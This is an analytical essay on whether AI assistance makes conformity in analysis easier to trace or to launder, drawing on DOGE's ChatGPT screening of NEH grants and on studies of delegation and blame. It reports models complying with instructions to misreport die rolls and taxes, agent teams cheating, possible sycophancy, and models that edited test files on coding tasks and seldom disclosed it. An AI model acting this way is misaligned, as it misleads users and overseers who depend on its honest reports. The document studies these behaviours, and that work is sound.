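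Some of the answers fit the question. ChatGPT flagged a documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which a white mob killed Black citizens of Louisiana, because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Other answers don't fit any version of the question. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a study of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, then summarized the project and added the tag "#DEI". That answer also begins with "This description highlights", although the full prompt quoted by the plaintiffs told ChatGPT not to write "this description". Either the model did not follow the instruction or Fox used more than one version of the prompt. A log of each request and its answer would show which happened.

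McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the staffers wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. That would be sycophancy, but her remark is a guess. ChatGPT could have inferred this from the repetition only if the requests were in the same conversation. If Fox sent each description in a separate conversation, the only evidence of what he wanted was the wording of a single prompt. One could test her suggestion by giving the same model the descriptions both ways and comparing the share of "Yes" answers. The low bar set by "at all" would explain many of those answers without sycophancy.

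### How many grants did ChatGPT flag?

Press accounts have confused several counts.

| Count | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Descriptions Fox sent to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants on Fox's combined list of those flagged by staff or by ChatGPT |
| About 400 | Biden-era grants that neither had flagged |
| 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists to cancel |
| About 40 | Biden-era grants spared |

Particle.news' *Court Filings Show DOGE Used ChatGPT to Purge NEH Grants* reports that the review labelled 1,057 of 1,163 proposals as DEI, which would be 91 per cent. The 1,163 appears to be a row number, because the descriptions fill rows 2 to 1163 of Fox's spreadsheet. More importantly, the 1,057 includes grants that staff had flagged, so it is not a count of ChatGPT's "Yes" answers.

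The plaintiffs' figures suggest a lower share. If the 400 or so unflagged grants were the ones for which ChatGPT answered "No", it answered "Yes" for about 760 of 1,162, or roughly two thirds. This estimate assumes that all 1,162 grants were still active, and may be quite inaccurate if they were not. Counting the answers in Fox's spreadsheet would give the exact share.

Press reports also give a figure of 97 per cent, which is the share of active grants that DOGE cancelled (1,477 of about 1,517). devtake's *A judge killed DOGE's grant purge* wrongly gives it as the share that ChatGPT flagged. Ascher makes a related error when he writes that DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants on the basis of ChatGPT's answers. Staff had flagged some of those grants, and nobody had flagged several hundred others.

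### From answer to cancellation

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations unchanged into a column headed "DEI Rationale", so editing did not add to their slant. *Grants Implicated by Equal Protection Claim* (2026), an extract the plaintiffs filed, shows that for grants staff had flagged, the same column reads "NEH identified DEI involvement". That entry omits the reason and whether the staff rating was high or low.

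The agency's leaders did not know that a model had written the rationales. Fox's email *NEH Grants* of 19 March 2025, which the plaintiffs filed in 2026, described the grants that staff had marked "N/A" as ones "we flagged for DEI involvement upon review", and didn't mention ChatGPT. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, had to judge the rationales as if Fox and his colleagues had written them.

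On 1 April he nevertheless recommended sparing every grant whose stated rationale showed no connection with DEI, and added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. The reviewer had noticed some of the errors but had no power to correct them, so hiding the customer's preference from him would have made no difference.

DOGE also targeted the grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox presumed a Biden-era grant was wasteful unless it matched the new administration's aims. McDonald and Wolfson could propose exceptions, mainly for projects on the American Revolution or ones whose cancellation would make the administration look bad. McDonald wrote to Fox that they had left off the list only projects that did not appear to conflict with the administration's aims, such as George Washington's papers. McDonald was now guessing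 what his superiors wanted, an example of anticipatory conformity within a directed process.

A "No" from ChatGPT therefore protected very few grants. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so the 40 or so survivors presumably came from the 400 that nobody had flagged. About nine in ten of those 400 still lost their funding. ChatGPT's answers determined the reason the spreadsheet listed for hundreds of cancellations, but the staffers might have cancelled most of the same grants without its answers.

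### Files, testimony and deleted messages

None of this was visible in the letters grantees received. They were nearly identical, said funds were being redirected toward the president's agenda, and gave no reason specific to the project. DOGE staff had typed McDonald's signature on them.

The government's first submission to the court consisted of 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. After McMahon ruled it incomplete, the government produced about 3,700 more. The model's answers had survived in a spreadsheet, unlike the drafts of police reports written in Axon Draft One, but getting the answers took a lawsuit and a court order.

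The prompt, the descriptions, the answers and the staff ratings come from files made at the time. Depositions in January 2026, some nine months after the cancellations, are the source for what Fox meant by the prompt, what he did not read and why he rejected advice. Neither kind of evidence is always better. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but his own email of 1 April contradicts him. On 31 March, however, Fox had written to McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this", and Cavanaugh later testified that there had been no such pressure from the White House and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. An investigator with only the emails would have concluded that the White House intervened that week.

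The American Council of Learned Societies says that McDonald and DOGE staff conducted official business about the cuts on the messaging app Signal, using messages set to delete themselves, and that this broke federal records law. The loss of these messages matters most for finding preferences that entered before Fox wrote his prompt. If a superior had named particular grants or subjects in the messages, the spreadsheet would look the same as if no one had.

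### Responsibility without shares

The government argued that ChatGPT had only brought out the context of the grant descriptions and informed the rationales. McMahon took this as an attempt to blame the model for any discrimination. SDNY Blog, a site on the New York federal court, quotes her comparing it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." As Ascher reports, she held that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and that the resulting classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

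McMahon's ruling settles who must answer for the classifications, and she didn't need to know how much ChatGPT contributed to reach it. If ChatGPT supplied only context, as the government claimed, Fox and Cavanaugh made the decisions themselves and their responsibility is even clearer. If ChatGPT effectively decided, they are still responsible because they handed it the decision and adopted the result. Her finding that DOGE lacked authority would also stand if Fox had picked every grant by hand.

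The rule is sensible, because an official who could shift responsibility to a model would have a reason to use a bad one, but an investigator cannot use it to find where a fix would help. A different prompt, a different model or a chairman with the power to say no might each have saved a different number of grants, and the government would be equally responsible for those still cancelled. The decision also came from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges.

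### The replay that would measure it

The main unknown is how many of the 1,162 grants ChatGPT would have flagged if Fox had asked a neutral question with a definition. Much of the material needed to find out is available. The American Council of Learned Societies (2026) gives the full prompt and lists the spreadsheet of descriptions and answers among the exhibits. But ChatGPT has run on many models, so an investigator would first have to establish which one Fox used and whether it is still available.

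The rewording test described earlier would then need at least four versions of the prompt:

- Fox's original.
- The original without "at all".
- "Does the following promote DEI?", with a definition.
- The third version, with the explanation before the verdict.

Running each version 20 times on every description would take about 93,000 short answers. The first version shows whether the model still behaves as it did for Fox. The order didn't define DEI, so supporters and opponents of DEI should each write a definition, and the investigator should report both results. The grants that staff had flagged should go through the same prompts, to show how many a second look would have cleared. Readers who don't know either set of labels could also judge a sample of grants from their full applications, to see how much the short descriptions left out.

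Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the original prompt flags 760 grants and the defined one flags 250. Fox's wording would then account for 510 labels, or two thirds of the total. If one in ten of those 510 grants had survived, as about one in ten of the unflagged grants did, the defined prompt would have saved about 51, or 3 per cent of the grants DOGE cancelled. Even that is probably too many, because few of the 510 would have concerned the American Revolution. The query's wording would therefore have had a large effect on the stated reasons for the cancellations but only a small effect on which grants were cancelled.

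The replay cannot show what Fox and Cavanaugh would have done with 510 fewer "Yes" answers. They might have spared more grants, or turned to the unflagged ones sooner. They testified that they presumed the unflagged grants were wasteful, which suggests the second possibility, but they said this after the fact and as defendants.

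## Whether AI assistance makes conformity easier to trace or easier to launder

The humanities grants case suggests that AI can make conformity both easier to trace and easier to launder. Outsiders could reconstruct how the grants were cancelled because Fox had typed his question and saved the answers, but those answers also let the government argue that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons.

The argument that AI makes a preference easier to trace has four premises.

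1. To find where a preference entered a paper, an investigator has to compare the paper with what the same process would have produced without the preference.
2. When an analyst works alone, nobody can make that comparison for a single paper. Most of her reasoning never reaches the page, and she can't forget what she knows about the customer.
3. An analyst who uses a model has to put part of her thinking into words, and software can save them.
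4. Anyone with the saved words and the same model can change one input and run the step again.

If all four hold, a preference that enters through the query or the model leaves evidence that it would not leave if it entered through an analyst's private judgement. This applies only to work that passes through the model. A preference that enters while the analyst edits by hand is about as hard to trace as it ever was.

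The argument that AI makes a preference easier to launder has five.

1. A person can convey a preference through a vague goal, without stating it or even admitting it to herself.
2. The model acts on that goal more readily than a colleague would.
3. Readers take the result for an independent finding.
4. Whoever set the goal, chose the model or approved the paper can point to someone else, or to the model.
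5. Runs are cheap, so someone can repeat them until a defensible version of the wanted answer turns up.

Reviewers passed most of the agents' reports in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, which is good evidence that a search can produce defensible versions. Research on cheating provides the evidence on vague goals and compliant machines.

### Thirteen experiments on cheating by proxy

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested what people do when a machine can cheat for them in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to a press release of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls and reported each one, earning a cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, so an honest report always earned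 35 cents, while reporting all sixes earned 60.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it.

| How the participant made the report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
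| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

Participants had to delegate in one study and could choose whether to delegate in another, where about half did. The results were nearly the same. The paper puts dishonesty with the dial at 84 to 88 per cent, which matches the press release's range of 12 to 16 per cent for honesty.

The figure for the dial is hard to interpret because only one of the seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. Choosing at random would have produced an honesty rate of 14 per cent, which is about what the researchers found. The participants weren't choosing at random, however. Between a third and a half of those counted as dishonest chose maximum profit, compared with the sixth expected by chance. The main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of the categories. Still, some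 participants may have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise. That would fit the laundering argument well, because a vague goal would then produce false reports for people who never decided to lie.

In later experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked the chatbot for more cheating than the human. But when the instructions called for cheating on every roll, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time and human agents 42 per cent, even though the humans earned a bonus for following instructions.

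Köbis and colleagues then tried a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and reported their income, on which they owed a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. When instructed to declare nothing, the machine complied 61 per cent of the time and human agents 26 per cent. Both were equally likely, at 35 per cent, to ignore the instruction and declare everything. The gap in compliance arose because 39 per cent of the humans declared part of the income, compared with only 4 per cent of the machine agents.

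The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the die-roll task, Llama complied with requests for full cheating 79 per cent of the time, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude complied 98 per cent of the time. Warnings reduced compliance, but a general reminder about honesty did much less than an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. An agency could not easily write such a ban for every question its analysts ask.

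No independent replication seems to have appeared, and developers have since released successors to all four models. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested newer models on a different task, in which AI agents worked in teams and could cheat. When a teammate stayed silent, no agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated, while 78 per cent did on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, 83 per cent on Kimi K3, and all of them on Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The premise that a model will do what a colleague would refuse may therefore hold in some offices and not others, depending on which model they bought.

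### From dice to assessments

Delegation probably has a smaller effect on an analyst than on the participants, who knew the true number and earned cash for misreporting it. An analyst with two photographs, one human source and an intercepted budget doesn't know the truth, and her reward is the adviser's goodwill. People who reported the rolls themselves were almost all honest because the lie would have been obvious to them. An analyst with mixed evidence can favour the adviser's answer without lying, so she may already do so when she works alone. And if she believes she is being thorough, she feels no guilt that delegating to a machine could reduce.

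Analysts also mostly instruct models in ordinary language, and when people did this in the experiments, they asked for much the same thing from a machine as from a human agent. In the tax task, they meant the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and the human agent 85.0 per cent. The large effect found with the dial is therefore weak evidence about how people use a chat window. It is more relevant to settings that a manager can adjust without saying what he wants, such as one that ranks drafts by "value to the customer".

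The loss of a reluctant colleague seems more likely to carry over from the experiments to analysis. If an analyst asks a junior for "the evidence that the programme has resumed", the junior may point out that the budget is empty. A junior who won't write "likely" may offer "roughly even chance", much as the human agents in the experiments declared part of the income. A pliable model would do neither. Nobody has repeated the experiments with analysts who know what their customer wants, so the size of this effect is a guess.

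### Moving the blame to the machine, or to the nearest person

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes how people use a technology or a procedure to avoid answering for a result. In their example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it but fears the anger of colleagues who teach it. She hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows want the subject gone, and when the colleagues complain, she says the committee decided.

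By their definition, a person launders her agency when all of the following are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She ensures that another person, process or thing plays a causal part in it.
3. She attributes qualities such as neutrality or reliability to what it does, openly or by implication.
4. In this way she obscures how far she caused the result.
5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for something she is responsible for.

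A manager would meet all five conditions if he wrote the adviser's view into the model's standing instructions and then told the adviser that the model had independently judged the programme to be active.

The definition doesn't cover every use of a model, because it depends on the requirement to give an account. Rubel and colleagues imagine a second chair who also knows how the committee will vote but sets it up because she believes in departmental democracy. She launders nothing, because setting up the committee is the only act she has to explain. They also discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a computer's estimate of his risk of reoffending. They don't count this as laundering, because the judge gave other reasons and the state's supreme court required judges to have them. A judge who had thought hard about the case but wrote only that he agreed with the score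 would have laundered his agency. By the same standard, an analyst who discloses her query and defends the conclusion in her own words has not laundered hers.

None of the five conditions requires an intention to deceive. Rubel and colleagues argue that a company that was merely negligent about its advertising software laundered whatever responsibility it had. An analyst who could have noticed that her query was loaded, but didn't, might therefore also be laundering responsibility. That makes the definition useful here, since people often conform without realising it.

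*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes blame moving in the opposite direction. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. For example, in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators. The operators relied on a misleading reading and shut off the emergency pumps. News coverage blamed human error, although the plant's designers and managers had helped cause the accident.

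An analyst could end up in the same position. Suppose she has an hour to approve a draft from a model she didn't choose, which works from instructions she can't see. If the instructions slant the draft, the paper still goes out under her name.

Blame for a single paper can shift twice. A manager puts the adviser's view into the instructions and presents the draft as the model's own judgement, which moves the blame from the manager to the model. When the paper turns out to be wrong, an inquiry finds the analyst's approval in the log, and the blame moves to the analyst rather than back to the manager.

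Experiments suggest that whether AI makes conformity easier to trace or to launder depends on who appears to have had a choice. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged an AI that hacked bank accounts after a user told it to make money. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated his blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When he had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the ratings were 49.7 and 73.7. Leaving out the method cut the user's blame by 37 points, which gives people a reason to keep their instructions vague. But the story gave no sign that this user wanted a crime, and participants might be harsher on someone who had hinted at it.

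The same study supports the premise that those involved can blame one another. When the story also included the AI's developer, people saw the user as less of a cause, but still saw the AI as just as much of a cause as before.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with a total of 1,801 participants. Participants read about a mistake by a two-member lending team at a bank, such as discrimination against applicants, without learning which member had caused it. They rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human. This was true even when they imagined themselves as that human. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that AI has little autonomy. They did not preregister the studies, and all four involved bank lending.

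Both findings can be right. In the hacking story, the AI visibly chose the crime, while in the bank nobody knew who had done what, so people may have blamed the member they thought was in charge. If so, the way an agency describes its software will affect who gets the blame. Press accounts called the CIA's first AI-generated report "fully autonomous", which would shift blame toward the machine, whereas calling a model an assistant would shift it toward the analyst. An investigator should ignore both descriptions, because neither changes what the model or the analyst did.

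### What tracing depends on

Tracing conformity requires records, which won't exist if a supplier deletes drafts by design, as Axon did. Somebody independent also has to be able to rerun the system. Rubel and colleagues describe how the Houston school district dismissed teachers partly because of scores from a private company's software. The teachers could not check their own scores. The district explained that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying to run the whole analysis again, which might change every other teacher's score. A language model's answers are easier to rerun because each can be rerun separately, but the system's owner still decides who may do it. If the managers whose instructions are in question control access, they can refuse to allow a rerun.

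Asking the model what happened cannot replace a rerun. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. The models cheated in 264 runs, for example by editing the file that tested their work, and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72 of those runs (27 per cent). Their answers to a separate questionnaire on how willing they were to take shortcuts were only weakly related to how often they cheated, though the estimate is imprecise because so few models were tested.

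An agency can fix storage and access by changing its rules, but it is much harder to stop analysts from settling a conclusion off the system. This is the weakest point in the argument for tracing. Analysts who knowingly slant a paper have a reason to keep the evidence out of the log, while those who conform without noticing do not, so tracing will mostly reveal unwitting conformity. That is useful for correcting papers, since much anticipatory conformity is probably unwitting. But tracing is a poor basis for punishment, because the people it exposes will often be the least to blame, and punishing them would teach their colleagues to work out their conclusions off the system.

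Logs also record some people in far more detail than others. The analyst's queries are logged with her name and the time, but a manager's remark in the corridor isn't logged at all, and the inspector can't examine the developer's training data. An inspector who assigns responsibility to whoever appears in the log will make the analyst a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for results she had limited control over.

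### What laundering depends on

A laundered preference stays hidden only as long as nobody sees the query or repeats the run. If readers could see in the paper that an analyst had asked for "the evidence that the programme has resumed", few would take the answer for an independent finding. Reruns with a neutral query would show how much the wording had affected the answer.

Vague goals hide less than they seem to. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants cheated more with the dial than with any other interface, but the dial also recorded exactly how far each participant had turned it. Anyone could rerun the program at "maximize accuracy" and get a total of 35 where the participant had reported 60. The rerun wouldn't show what the participant intended, but it would measure the effect of the goal they set. This check isn't possible with a hint to a human colleague, which leaves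 no setting to change back. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

The first person able to check is often the customer. An adviser who believes that the programme is active, and receives a paper supporting that belief, has little reason to ask how the analyst worded the query. Disclosure to the customer alone would therefore expose problems mainly in papers the customer dislikes, which would add to the pressure to conform. The grantees in the humanities case had lost money and could sue, but nobody outside the government is likely to see a secret assessment for years. In intelligence, the check therefore has to come from an inspector, a legislative committee or a rival agency.

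### When the model leans the same way for everyone

Suppose that a model's training adds 10 percentage points to the estimate in every draft about the weapons programme, whoever asks and however they word the question. In the experiment proposed earlier, the four groups of analysts averaged 40, 50, 50 and 70 per cent. With this model they would average 50, 60, 60 and 80. The differences between the groups would not change, so the experiment would estimate the effects of knowledge and wording correctly but miss the added 10 points. Comparing analysts' queries, or their choices among drafts, would miss them too.

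Agents running on the same model can all behave alike. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, all 180 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and none of the 180 on Claude Opus 5.5 did, whatever their teammate did. A study of only one of these models would have found no differences between its agents to explain. In an office, this uniformity could look like good evidence. If ten analysts use the same model and all conclude that the programme is probably active, they have in effect consulted one source ten times, but their supervisor may think that ten people have independently confirmed it.

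Neither argument deals with this well. Tracing the lean by replay would require retraining the model without the official speeches, which would cost far more than any inspector could spend. The laundering argument assumes that somebody put the preference in, but here the adviser's view may have reached the paper through years of published accusations, without anyone in the office passing it on. If so, nobody has laundered anything unless somebody discovers the lean and still presents the model as neutral. The analyst who signs the paper is still the easiest person to blame.

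Someone may also have chosen a model for its lean. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing its past reports. People preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. An office that bought whichever model the adviser liked best would be doing something similar. An agency should therefore keep records of the purchase too, including which models it compared, what each one wrote and who made the choice.

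To detect a uniform lean, an investigator needs a comparison from outside the office. Other models and invented country names can help, as described earlier. An agency can also have some analysts answer the same question from the same evidence without a model. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, as assumed before, about 36 analysts in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point gap. A gap would not show which group was right, since people working alone can lean too. This comparison works best before the agency adopts the model, because analysts who have read its drafts every day for two years may have absorbed its lean, which would narrow the gap.

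### Which outcome is more likely

Tracing is more likely to succeed when the system saves everything automatically, before anyone has a reason to hide it, and when someone who doesn't answer to the customer can open the files and rerun the same version of the model. It also helps if analysts can admit to a loaded query without risking their jobs. Under these conditions, a model probably makes unwitting conformity easier to find than it was when analysts worked alone.

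Laundering is more likely where managers can shape the answer through settings or standing instructions that readers never see, where the model's answers are easily swayed, and where the agency presents its output as an independent view. A tight deadline, an easily swayed model and a records policy that keeps only the final text would be enough to cause it, without any conspiracy.

American intelligence agencies seem closer to the second situation. Their published standards mainly cover the finished paper, federal guidance would let an agency discard most drafts, and secrecy keeps outsiders from examining the work. Their internal rules may be stricter. An agency could test its own practice by picking one of last month's papers at random and asking someone outside the office to find the queries, restore the instructions and reproduce the model's draft. If that person can't do it so soon after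 publication, an inspector looking into a dispute two years later is unlikely to succeed.
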